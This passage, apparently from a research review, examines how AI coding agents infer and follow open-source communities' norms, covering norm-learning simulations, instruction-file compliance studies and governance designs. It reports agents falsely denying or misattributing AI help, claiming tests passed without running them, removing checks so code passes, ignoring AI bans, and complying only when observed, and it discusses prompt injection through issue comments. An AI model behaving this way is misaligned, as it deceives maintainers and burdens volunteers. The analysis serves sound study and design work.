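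The second step assumes that the two observations are independent once we know whether the bug is reserved. Among reserved bugs, and likewise among unreserved ones, an offer of mentoring must be no more likely when the maintainers have left an easy fix undone than when they haven't. This may be false, because a friendly but overworked maintainer might leave easy fixes undone without reserving them and offer to mentor anyone who takes them on. If that raised the chance of a mentoring offer on an unreserved, unfixed bug from 0.2 to 0.5, the final probability would be only 0.78.

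Repeated observations make the problem worse. If the agent saw three easy fixes left undone and treated them as independent evidence that the project reserves such bugs, it would raise its probability that this norm exists from 0.3 to 0.99. But all three might have the same cause, such as a maintainer being ill for a month.

The result also depends on the starting probability. If that were 0.1, the original two observations would raise it to only 0.70. An agent could estimate these numbers from a project's history, but many projects are too small to provide enough cases.

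### When several purposes fit the same behaviour

Even if the agent correctly concludes that a bug is off limits, it may not know why. Suppose a project's maintainers always close agents' pull requests for good first issues. At least three purposes would explain this, and each has different implications for other cases.

| Possible purpose | An agent fixes a harder bug | An experienced person fixes a good first issue |
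|---|---|---|
| Keeping easy tasks for beginners | May be welcome | Unwelcome |
| Avoiding code with uncertain copyright | Unwelcome | Welcome |
| Sparing reviewers from unreliable code | Depends on how far they trust the agent | Welcome |

If the closures are equally likely under all three purposes, watching more of them won't help the agent choose among the purposes, because Bayes' rule multiplies each purpose's probability by the same number and leaves their proportions unchanged. The agent needs an observation that is more likely under some purposes than others. For example, if the maintainers also turn away an experienced person from a good first issue, the first purpose becomes much more likely.

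An agent that learned only the rule might avoid every issue with the label but still do harm by taking an equally easy one that a maintainer had described as "nice for a beginner" and hadn't yet labelled. An agent that knew the rule's purpose would leave both alone.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that people can reason about a norm's purpose and adapt the norm to new circumstances, which their simulated players can't do. In principle, a newcomer could apply Bayes' rule to possible purposes as well as possible rules, but it would need to know what behaviour to expect from each purpose. None of these simulations tests that.

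Some methods fail even to apply a norm learned in one place to another. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put newcomers into simulated cafés, banks and other rooms with 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving by the left-hand door or queuing in a zigzag. One kind of newcomer learned from scratch by trial and error, with a million steps of practice for each norm. It finished its task without breaking the norm in only 8% of tests in the familiar room and 2% in new ones. The best human attempts at each norm succeeded 88% of the time in both familiar and new rooms.

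Training with penalties for breaking norms or bumping into others also made this learner less useful. It reached only about 11% of its goals, compared with all of them when it trained without penalties. In the familiar room, the three strongest language models did much better than this learner and the other four did worse. The models learned mainly from their own punishments.

Success in NormGym still wouldn't prove that a newcomer could recognise a purpose, because its designers deliberately chose norms that have none.

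### What small game worlds leave out

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their newcomer a list of possible norms that included all the correct ones. Nobody could write such a list for a real project. The newcomer could also see everything the other players did and had a good idea of what they wanted. In real projects, maintainers discuss some matters in private and volunteer for many different reasons.

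Punishment is easy to recognise in these games. NormGym marks an offender with a red cross, whereas a maintainer who means no may write "interesting idea, maybe later". Li and colleagues acknowledge that NormGym's norms never change and that everyone sees each punishment at once. In a real project, members may also disagree about a norm, or enforce it only when they have time. Some recent simulations don't require agents to learn the norms at all. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), for instance, tells agents the norms and studies what happens when they can report one another for breaking them.

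The games also provide little evidence of what a player would do if nobody could find out, because in the berry games a player's colour often revealed what it had just done. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that rewards can teach an AI system only to weigh what it would lose by a violation against what it would gain, so it may comply only where others would notice. An agent trained this way might leave good first issues alone under its own name but take them under a new account.

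The berry game in which groups chose a colour ran for about 450 million steps, and players could offend one another as often as they needed to without harming anyone outside the game. An agent that learned the same way on GitHub would use up volunteers' time with every mistake. Learning by watching takes much less of the community's time, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method needed far less experience, but it depended on the list of possible norms.

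Finally, the players in these games can't explain themselves, but a maintainer can write that an issue is for beginners. An agent could use that one sentence to distinguish between possible purposes of a norm that it couldn't tell apart from a hundred closed pull requests. It could also ask, although somebody would have to take the time to answer.

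## Tests of language models: applying a community's norms

Unlike the players in those simple games, a language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about human customs, and researchers can ask it to describe a norm. To respect a norm, an agent must be able to state it, apply it to particular cases and act on it in its own work. For example, an agent that can say what good first issues are for may not recognise that posting a solution as a comment defeats that purpose, or it may recognise this and post the solution anyway because its operator wants the bug fixed. Most tests measure only one or two of these abilities, and success at one doesn't guarantee the others.

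### Sharing a fishery

Some of the earliest tests looked at how models act when restraint benefits everyone. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good.

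If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the lake refills. If each catches 12, the remaining 40 tons grow back to only 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and two equivalent settings, a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Most of the others exhausted it within the first two months.

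The researchers then tried a version of the moral question "What if everybody does that?" by telling the agents that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. But this statement also gave the agents the sustainable limit, and models that were better at working out the limit themselves had already done better in the simulation. The improvement may therefore have come more from help with arithmetic than from moral reasoning.

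*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with three runs per set-up. Large models could sustain the fishery with or without the extra sentence, while smaller ones failed without it.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did not always cooperate better than ordinary chat models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round and let them put any number into a common pool. The pool grew by 60%, and its members shared it equally. With all seven in one pool, an agent got back only about 0.23 of each token it put in, so it ended up with more by keeping its tokens, even though the whole group would have more if everyone gave. On average, people in an earlier experiment gave 18.3 tokens, the chat model Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7, and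 the reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4.

The evidence that reasoning is to blame is less clear than the title suggests. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, gave 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting and 12.6 at its high one. The difference between o1-mini and the chat models may come from something else in their training.

Reasoning also helped in a newer version of the fishery. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write laws as short programs and vote on them. With plenty of fish, groups got through 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75.0% of runs with laws and 52.5% without, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed everyone, laws alone made almost no difference. Under this scarcity, longer reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5%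 to 27.5%, but every successful group had removed some of its members. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, but not the strongest models of 2026.

In all these games, agents manage a shared resource among themselves. They know how the resource works and need it themselves, whereas an agent on GitHub arrives after people have settled their norms and may lose nothing if the maintainers burn out. Piatti and colleagues came a little closer to that situation, though still without people, when they added a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit to a group of four established agents. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

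### Judging edits and comments

Wikipedia's neutrality policy is a good test of whether a model can apply a norm, because the policy is detailed but editors still argue about what it requires. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested whether three models could tell passages that editors had flagged as biased from the editors' neutral rewrites, using equal numbers of each. The best result was 64% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the models the text of the policy or ten of the editors' earlier decisions made no significant difference. ChatGPT 3.5 labelled passages as biased too often and Mistral Medium too rarely, so each model seemed to apply its own standard of neutrality.

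When GPT-4 rewrote biased passages, it removed 79% of the words that editors had removed. It also made many changes that had nothing to do with neutrality, and it added more words than it removed, whereas editors removed more than they added. Most of the crowdworkers who compared the versions without knowing their source found GPT-4's more neutral. A reader might therefore be happy with such a rewrite, but another editor would have to check everything the model had added.

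These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But in the interviews Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, Wikipedia editors still reported that models' text often broke the policies on neutrality, verifiable sources and original research.

Tests on Reddit have found a similar weakness. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kolla and colleagues in which a model that had the rules of nine subreddits passed 92% of the acceptable posts but caught only 43% of the violations. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) also found that models were only moderately accurate, and that they did worse on local rules than on widely shared ones against incivility and hate speech. An agent new to a community is most likely to break its local rules, because it can't learn them from how people behave elsewhere.

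Models can apply a community's rules better when shown its past decisions. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested how well two systems could tell whether a comment broke a subreddit's rules and, if so, which one. Showing one system how moderators had handled similar comments in the same subreddit raised the share of violations for which it picked the right rule from 37.1% to 62.3%. In another of the study's evaluations, past decisions raised that system's overall accuracy only from 48.4% to 53.6%, and always answering that no rule had been broken would have scored 50%. Ashkinaze and colleagues had chosen their examples at random within a topic, so close matches may be more useful than random examples.

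Moderators also disagree with one another, which limits how high such scores can go. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of these disagreements, had six models predict whether Reddit moderators would approve or remove a comment. A prediction scored as wrong may match what another moderator of the same forum would have decided.

### Working out an unwritten norm

NormGym, the simulation with arbitrary norms in cafés and banks, lets researchers compare a model's guess about a norm with its behaviour. In the tests by Li and colleagues, each model spent 200 steps in a room, watching the others there and regularly writing down its guess. It then carried out new tasks using its final guess.

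Claude Opus 5 did best, finishing its task without breaking the norm in 55.3% of tests in the familiar room and 51.3% in new ones. In the familiar room, GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%. Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals, so the tasks themselves were not the main difficulty. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its success rate from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not having worked out the norm.

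The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, though the models kept breaking norms and getting punished. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that nobody was allowed to move close to a member of another group. It saw others do so 173 times without punishment, but gave up the belief only when somebody punished it for one of its own moves. An agent that learned this way on GitHub could read a hundred old reviews and still need a maintainer to correct it directly.

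Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other players' actions. Its success rate on norms it hadn't seen rose only from 0% to 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from watching other players.

Other tests use norms that a model could already know. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) has 550 simulated everyday scenarios in which an agent can reach its goal with or without breaking a social norm that its instructions don't mention. *BARC-Bench* (2026) does something similar with office requests that look harmless but can lead to a harmful breach, such as revealing too early that a colleague is leaving. The agent can complete some of these tasks safely by using the company's records, but others need a decision from the user.

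A good score on either test would show that a model recognises when a familiar norm applies, but not that it could learn a convention peculiar to one project, such as Flask's ban on issue numbers in commit messages.

### Following instruction files

A project can save agents from guessing its norms by writing them in AGENTS.md or a similar file that coding agents read when they start work. Tests of these files measure whether agents follow stated norms.

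McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to put the comment "@tracked" at the start of every function it wrote or changed. Over 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the length of the configuration file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction around, split the guidance over several files and added a contradictory instruction. None of these changes had a detectable effect on compliance. But each further function in a session was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of compliance. The decline was uneven, and much of it came within the first three or four functions. An agent that follows a project's conventions at first may therefore still need a check at the end.

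The wording of the instruction matters more. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues tested four versions of a similar instruction on 86 tasks in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026). The table gives the percentage of sessions in which every new or changed function had the comment.

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment" | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
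| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify" a function, add it | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify" a function without it | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The reason was that an audit system used the comment to find functions an agent had touched. Adding the reason made almost no difference to Opus 5, lowered Sonnet 5's compliance and raised gpt-oss-120b's. This is weak evidence against explaining the purpose of a norm, because the instruction already covered every case in the test and the agent never had to use the reason to decide what to do. Tsuchida and colleagues also tried only one sentence of each kind, and another sentence might have given a different result.

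Real instruction files contain more varied instructions. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared such files with 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories and could check 2,053 instructions. Agents followed the average instruction 59.8% of the time, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit checked and 37.3% in none. So a maintainer who finds that an agent obeys a few rules can't assume that it obeys the rest.

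These figures are rough. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, although a similar split appeared among those with at least five. A language model wrote the programs that checked compliance, and only 71.3% of a sample of these programs tested the instruction as written. The study also can't show what agents would have done without the files, and it excludes instructions such as "run the linter", which may leave no trace in the code.

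Checking only the finished work can also make an agent look more compliant than it was. In the records of their tests of projects' AI rules, Yang and colleagues found agents built on GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro that disclosed AI help but credited it to Claude. Some agents ticked a box confirming that no AI was involved. Others wrote that all tests had passed when they had not run them. A project that checked only for a completed disclosure form would have accepted some of these false statements.

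### From tests to real communities

No published test appears to place an agent in an unfamiliar community of real people and measure whether it learns their norms. NormGym comes closest, but simple programs control all the other members. Voria and colleagues studied real projects, but those projects provided written instructions for agents, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that arrives uninvited and has to find the norms itself.

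An operator's instructions can also make an agent behave quite differently from the same model in a test. Most of these tests give the model a fairly neutral task, whereas MJ Rathbun's file contained an instruction not to stand down. In one of Rehm's experiments, models voted on a law that would remove them from the group, and the share of votes in favour ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on a single sentence about what the models should value. That vote was very unlike anything that happens on a wiki, and an operator's wording may matter less there. Still, a model's score under neutral instructions is a poor guide to what it will do for an operator who wants as many merged pull requests as possible.

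Even a polite operator can create a conflict by asking an agent for a fix to a project that bans AI contributions. A useful follow-up would repeat Yang and colleagues' tests with an operator who says that respecting the project matters more than finishing the task.

A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it normally would. *Trilemma* (2026) places agents in a simulated company, where they read and write Slack messages for an employee and must follow a norm about what they may repeat from private conversations. To avoid raising suspicion, it used other models to check the set-up for signs that it was a test. Removing such signs makes a test more realistic, but it doesn't show how much suspicion changes a model's behaviour. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same tasks with and without the signs.

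Suspecting a test could also make an agent behave worse. If it mistook a real wiki for part of the test, it might see no reason to avoid making work for the volunteers. OpenAI was testing the agents that filled DseWiki, though it isn't clear whether the agents thought anyone would have to clean up after them.

Finally, many tests end before anyone in the community could respond. In Yang and colleagues' tests, for instance, no maintainer could object, so no agent had to respond well to an objection. In some of McMillan's runs, Claude Opus 4.7 asked a question instead of writing code. McMillan reported these runs separately because they contained no functions to score. In a real project, the maintainers may want an agent to ask first.

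## Designs: building agents and communities that can work together

An operator who wants an agent to behave well in a volunteer project has to give it more than a task and a copy of the code. The evidence so far suggests a procedure with seven steps:

1. Identify: find out which community governs the place and where it takes contributions.
2. Read: check the current rules, the open work and some past decisions.
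3. Infer: work out what the task or page is for.
4. Decide: act, ask or leave the task alone.
5. Disclose: state that an agent did the work and who operates it, in the form the community uses.
6. Pace: send no more than reviewers can absorb.
7. Accept: take a refusal as final unless the community offers a way to appeal.

Nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure in a working community. Reasonable evidence supports some of the steps, while others rest more on common sense.

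### Before the agent starts work

Developers don't always take contributions in the place where an agent finds their code. When Gao and colleagues analysed pull requests from 50 projects, they left out Linux and the database system PostgreSQL because both projects' GitHub pages are copies and their developers mainly handle contributions elsewhere. The hosting platform may also have its own rules. Raskin and colleagues mention that Codeberg, a smaller rival of GitHub, has changed its terms of service to ban contributions generated by language models. An agent that read only the guide of a project hosted there would miss the ban. No study seems to have measured how often agents send contributions to the wrong place or miss a platform's rules.

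The case for reading first is stronger. Among the pull requests marked as slop that Raskin and colleagues could still read, maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 and a breach of its ordinary guidelines in 88. They closed or marked 76 because they duplicated another open pull request and 18 because somebody had already fixed the problem. An agent could have checked most of this in minutes. But an agent that reads a rule may not follow it. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested mostly ignored bans on AI contributions, even when the ban was quoted to them.

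Two-thirds of the slop pull requests linked to an issue, so most senders had found a reported problem. But in 15 cases maintainers objected that the issue belonged to another contributor or that members were still discussing what to do about it.

Working out a purpose that nobody has stated is harder, and of all the steps, this one has the least evidence that agents can do it. An operator could at least make mistakes easier to catch by having the agent write down, before it starts, what it thinks the task is for, which comment or past decision supports that, and one action the purpose would rule out. For a good first issue, that action might be "posting the solution as a comment". An agent that can't name one has probably read the label without working out its purpose.

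### When to act, ask or leave a task alone

Suppose an agent has found a bug that the maintainers may be reserving for a beginner. Let p be the probability that they are. A welcome fix is worth 1, taking a reserved task costs 5, and asking costs 0.1, mostly in maintainers' time. If the agent asks, assume that it gets a correct answer and follows it. The average results are:

- Acting: (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p
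- Asking: (1 − p) − 0.1 = 0.9 − p
- Leaving it alone: 0

Asking is better than acting when p is above 0.02, and better than leaving the task alone when p is below 0.9. So when questions impose little burden, the agent should ask in nearly every doubtful case.

But the burden of asking grows when many agents do it. One question might take a maintainer a minute, while fifty would take most of an hour and bury beginners' questions. If that burden rises to 0.5, asking yields 0.5 − p and is best only when p is between 0.1 and 0.5.

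| Probability that the task is reserved | Act | Ask, at a cost of 0.1 | Ask, at a cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.78 | −3.68 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| 0.95 | −4.7 | −0.05 | −0.45 |

When questions are burdensome, agents ask fewer of them, which causes two kinds of harm. In one result for the invented bug in the section on simulations, the probability that the bug was reserved for a beginner was 0.78. At that probability, an agent that would otherwise ask leaves the bug alone, and the project loses a fix whenever the bug was in fact free. At 0.08, the agent goes ahead without asking, and about one time in twelve it takes a beginner's task. Communities therefore can't rely on asking alone. They do better when they write each reply down where agents will look, so that it serves every later agent.

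The figure of 5 is a judgement, and it should vary with the damage a breach would do. If the figure were only 1, acting would yield 1 − 2p, and the agent could go ahead without asking as long as p was below 0.1.

Whose losses the agent counts matters even more. An operator who wants merged pull requests and loses nothing when maintainers close one would set the loss from a breach at 0. Acting would then yield 1 − p, which is better than asking at every value of p below 1, so a more accurate estimate of p wouldn't change the agent's behaviour. The operator, the developer who trained the model, or a community that can impose a penalty has to make the agent count the maintainers' time and the beginner's lost chance.

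### Once the agent contributes

An agent instructed to disclose AI use everywhere can break a project's rules by doing so. ai-policy.dev's *AI Contribution Policies* offers four policies that projects can copy, and one of them, "Human Responsible", forbids notes that disclose AI use, on the grounds that contributors needn't say which tools they used as long as the work is their own. The same policy requires human authorship, so an autonomous agent shouldn't be submitting anything there anyway, but the ban is a problem for someone whose coding tool adds a credit line automatically.

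Elsewhere, disclosure may count against an agent. For 117 of the pull requests Raskin and colleagues studied, the maintainers' only objection was that the work looked AI-generated, and disclosure makes that objection more likely. Nobody has measured how much more likely, or whether naming the operator helps. The argument for naming the operator is based on cases such as MJ Rathbun's, where maintainers had to wait six days for somebody who could switch the agent off.

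An agent can set its pace by checking how many pull requests the maintainers have dealt with in recent weeks and how long the oldest have been waiting. A simple rule is to keep only one pull request open at a time, as Matplotlib already asks of beginners. Size matters too, since maintainers refused 37 of the slop pull requests for being unreasonably large or small.

An agent whose change is refused should stay polite, save the decision in whatever notes it keeps, and not send the same change again from another account. It should also answer reviewers' questions, because maintainers closed 20 pull requests after the sender stopped responding. Some projects offer an appeal. Electron, a tool for building desktop programs, has a bot that closes suspicious pull requests and invites people to resubmit if it has made an error. Only 4.1% of the senders in the study protested, but most of the senders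 may have been people, so this is weak evidence about how agents behave.

### Writing norms for machines to read

AGENTS.md is the obvious place to put norms for agents, but few projects use it that way. In June 2026, Gao and colleagues found the file in 20 of the 50 projects they examined, and 29 had some instruction file for agents. These files mostly covered commands, tests and coding conventions, so an agent could learn how to build the software without learning whether its pull request was welcome. Half of the projects had some rule or hint about AI somewhere, but only 5 classified contributions by risk and only 2 stated what evidence must accompany a risky or AI-generated change. Gao and colleagues picked the projects for variety, so these shares don't represent GitHub as a whole.

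A project could close part of this gap with two sentences, such as "Leave good first issues to people, because we use them to train newcomers. Please don't post solutions to them either." The reason in the first sentence would help an agent decide whether to leave an easy bug alone when nobody had labelled it yet.

A project can copy one of the four policies on ai-policy.dev more quickly than it can write its own. They range from "AI Allowed", the only one that explicitly permits submissions by agents, to "AI Disallowed". Under "Human Voice", contributors may use AI to write code but have to write the text themselves. The project saves its chosen policy in a file called AI_POLICY.md and links to it from the contributing guide, which gives agents a predictable place to look. But none of the four reserves tasks for beginners, so a project would have to add any such purpose of its own to the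 text.

The most elaborate design is the Agent Governance Manifest, which Gao and colleagues proposed in July 2026. A project keeps it as a pair of files, one for people and one in a structured format for software. It works in five stages:

1. The project divides its code into risk zones. In the prototype, documentation is low risk, tests are medium, the core of the program is high, and login code or the list of outside software it depends on is critical.
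2. The manifest sets out what evidence a change in each zone needs, such as test results, known limitations and a linked issue.
3. The contributor's agent finds which zones the change touches and drafts the evidence.
4. A person checks the draft and, for riskier changes, confirms that they take responsibility for it.
5. A maintainer, perhaps with an agent's help, compares the evidence with the manifest and decides whether to merge.

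Prompts and failed attempts stay private, because maintainers need to check the change and not how somebody arrived at it.

In a controlled trial, 15 people used AI tools to review five invented changes each, some with the manifest's materials and some with ordinary ones. They identified the project's risk level exactly in 37 of 38 reviews with the manifest and 15 of 37 without. The difference is large, but the manifest's materials included a risk summary, and without them reviewers had to guess how the project classified its files. The trial shows that reviewers use such information when they have it, but not that they made better decisions about the code or spent less time on it.

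Another 15 people prepared evidence for three changes each. All 45 final packages had the right risk level and approval status, and 41 met every formal requirement. But nobody changed the risk level or the evidence between the agent's draft and the final version. The drafts may have been good, or people may have confirmed them without looking very hard, in which case the confirmation would protect maintainers less than it appears to. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the manifest can't stop an agent from inventing its evidence, and no working project has tested it.

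The manifest has a more basic limitation for unwritten norms, because its risk zones are based on danger to the software. A spelling mistake that a project is saving for a beginner would fall in the lowest zone and get the lightest checks, although an agent that corrected it would defeat the purpose of saving it. A project could add a zone for reserved tasks, but only after somebody had noticed the norm and written it down.

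Manita and Amari outline a more gradual approach with three levels. At the first, a small project would acknowledge the burden on reviewers and protect beginners' tasks. At the highest, it would also set rate limits and waiting periods and record reviewers' workload. They leave open which level suits which project because the evidence to decide doesn't exist yet.

### Limits on who may contribute

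A platform can block an agent's contributions even if the agent hasn't read or followed a project's written norms. According to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), projects have been able since February to turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who can already change the code directly. In June, GitHub (2026) added a cap on how many pull requests a user who isn't a collaborator can have open at once. Drafts don't count towards the cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that an agent's pull requests count towards its user's cap. The user therefore has to choose which work to send first.

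In GitHub's announcement, a maintainer of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, says the cap has "helped us want to review pull requests again". GitHub chose this testimonial, but it fits the complaint that a flood of bad work takes the pleasure out of reviewing.

A cap on pull requests per account does less when the work is spread across many accounts. In the data that Raskin and colleagues collected, 256 accounts sent 291 slop pull requests to Click, a Python library for command-line programs. Even a rule of one pull request per account for life would have stopped only 35 of them, or 12%. For Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, 298 accounts sent 454, so the same rule would have stopped 156, or 34%. A cap on open pull requests would stop fewer still, because maintainers typically closed them within hours, which let the sender open another. Such a cap also can't catch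 an operator who sends one pull request to each of several hundred projects, a problem GitHub says it is looking into.

With vouching, an existing member speaks up for a newcomer, who can then contribute more freely. GitHub's list of users exempt from a project's cap on open pull requests is a simple version. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Edouard Choinière (2026) of GRASS, a mapping program, told colleagues that he left the project's list empty until somebody complained, so that the cap would still apply if an attacker took over a trusted member's account.

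Maintaining such a list takes time, so GitHub has begun to automate it. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, reports that since 28 October a project can automatically exempt accounts that have reached a certain age or had a certain number of pull requests merged in that project. An earlier merge is some evidence of good work. Age is much weaker evidence, because an operator can register accounts and wait. An age threshold also defeats the purpose of vouching, because it exempts patient spammers but not sincere beginners with new accounts.

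Chiang argues that all these limits deal with volume but don't solve the problem of trust. The attackers behind the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm released malicious code through accounts that other developers already trusted. Chiang worries more about another setting, from June, that lets only collaborators open issues, because people who don't write code mainly use issues to report problems. A project that adopted it could lose somebody like Neil James, who first came to Balter's plugin with a bug report.

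Each of these tools replaces a judgement with something that software can check, and some of the norm's meaning gets lost on the way.

| Tool | What it settles | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | How to build, test and format a change | Whether anyone wants the change |
| Ready-made policy | Which uses of AI are allowed | The project's own reasons, which would guide an agent in new cases |
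| Governance manifest | What evidence each kind of change needs | Purposes that have nothing to do with technical risk |
| Cap on open pull requests | How much one account can send at once | The difference between five careful fixes and five careless ones |
| Automatic exemption | Who may exceed the cap | Any member's knowledge of the person |
| Collaborators only | Who may send code | The stranger with one good fix |

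People and agents may also be tempted to pass a check without doing what it was meant to ensure. The maintainers of Refined GitHub, a browser extension, expect contributors to test their changes, and their bot asks for a screenshot or video as proof. An agent can supply a screenshot of something it has hardly tested. In one pull request to the monitoring tool Uptime Kuma, the sender removed the settings for the project's automated checks so that the code would pass.

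Automated checks can still save a lot of time where software can test what matters. Maintainers of curl spend no time on a pull request until it has passed about 200 automated jobs, and Chiang reports that pull requests have not been a problem for them. The same checks apply to strangers and long-standing members. However, a test suite cannot check whether a task should go to a beginner.

Platforms can also set limits too centrally. Since August, an organisation on GitHub can apply one pull request cap to all its projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). That saves work, but a cap that suits the organisation's busiest project may be wrong for a small one that is short of contributors.

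### Whose instructions come first

Developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and these affect how much weight an agent gives to a community its operator may not care about. One goal in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to prevent serious harm to users "or others", which would cover a maintainer. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms, which would seem to include a project's contribution rules.

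But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and its models take instructions through a chain of command made up of the company, developers who build on its models, and users. OpenAI wrote earlier that it wants models to follow this chain even when some people disagree with the result in a particular case. A project's maintainers aren't in the chain. The model should consider their rules, but an operator's explicit instruction may outweigh them.

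Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar structure. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build on the model, and users. It should treat instructions it finds in a file or on a web page as information, and it should not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. Under both companies' documents, an agent must not wrong a maintainer but does not take orders from one.

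General values don't settle the hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice, and objects that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to make hard choices. A model faces such a choice when an operator asks it for a fix to a project that bans AI contributions.

A sensible division of authority lets the operator decide what the agent works on and the community decide what enters its project. If the operator asks for a fix to a project that bans AI contributions, the agent can write it for the operator's own copy of the software and explain why it won't submit the fix to the project. De Icaza's team did much the same after Godot rejected the team's fix.

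If the agent breaks a rule, the operator should answer for it, because only the operator both chose the task and can stop the agent. The developer shares responsibility if the model had read the norm but did not follow it. In practice, maintainers may find nobody to hold responsible. Manita and Amari point out that the maintainers who dealt with MJ Rathbun were its targets, not its users. They found that neither the projects' policies nor the regulations they examined, including the EU's AI Act, covered an agent's attack on a non-user after a refusal. Regulators also tend to assume they can identify whoever deployed a system, but many open-source contributors use made-up names. Manita and Amari suggest that platforms verify agents' identities and add "autonomous agent" to the reasons for reporting an account.

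### Objections to deference

An agent that takes its cues from a project's text is easier to attack, because anyone can comment on a public issue, and a comment could contain an instruction to upload the operator's passwords. The best protection is to let project text narrow what the agent does but never widen it. In response to a comment, the agent can leave a task alone or run a formatting tool, but it can't send data anywhere or exceed what its operator has allowed. A false "please don't fix this" can then only delay a fix. That delay could be serious for a security hole, so the agent should also check who wrote the comment and give more weight to a maintainer or to a file that only maintainers can change. Some risk remains because running a project's tests means running its code, so the agent should run them where the code can't reach anything valuable.

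Another objection is that overworked maintainers may never give the answers the procedure relies on. The agent should treat silence as a refusal, because silence isn't consent. This makes asking less useful, but if maintainers answer half of all questions, asking in the example yields 0.5 × (1 − p) − 0.1 and is still the best choice when p is between about 0.11 and 0.8. An agent that treated silence as permission would have a reason to ask the busiest maintainers, who are the least likely to say no.

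Some norms are unfair or out of date, and agents that always deferred would help to preserve them. Perhaps more projects would drop their bans, as NetBox did, if their maintainers saw more good work. But an operator can argue against a ban without breaking it, for example by linking to a working fix in a discussion or proposing a change to the rules, as Manita did at SymPy.

The objection is much stronger when an agent enforces a norm on other people. On Transformers, a bot flags pull requests from senders with new accounts or an unusual burst of activity. This probably catches some spam, but every beginner has a new account at first. If an agent stays away because of such a rule, the project loses one contribution, but an agent that applies the rule to thousands of people could shut out many of the newcomers the project needs. Deference is therefore a poor reason for an agent to act against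 other people, even though it is a good reason for the agent to hold back. The project's maintainers should be able to see and reverse each enforcement decision.

The hardest objection is that perfectly behaved agents can still crowd people out. Imagine a project with 20 easy bugs a month that nobody has labelled. Five agents, each run by a different operator, fix four bugs each, one at a time, with full disclosure and clean code. The maintainers are pleased with every fix. No agent breaks a norm or takes more than a fifth of the bugs, but together they leave none for a beginner who arrives at the end of the month.

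No agent can prevent this by behaving well on its own, because the harm comes from the agents' combined activity. GitHub's cap doesn't help either, since it applies to each account separately. A project could limit the share of its open pull requests that come from agents, but it would need to know which pull requests those are.

A waiting period might be simpler. Agents would leave every easy bug alone for, say, a month, and could then take whatever no person had claimed. Newcomers leave most good first issues untouched, so agents could still have plenty to do. Users would wait longer for some fixes, which is acceptable for a misaligned button but not for a security hole.
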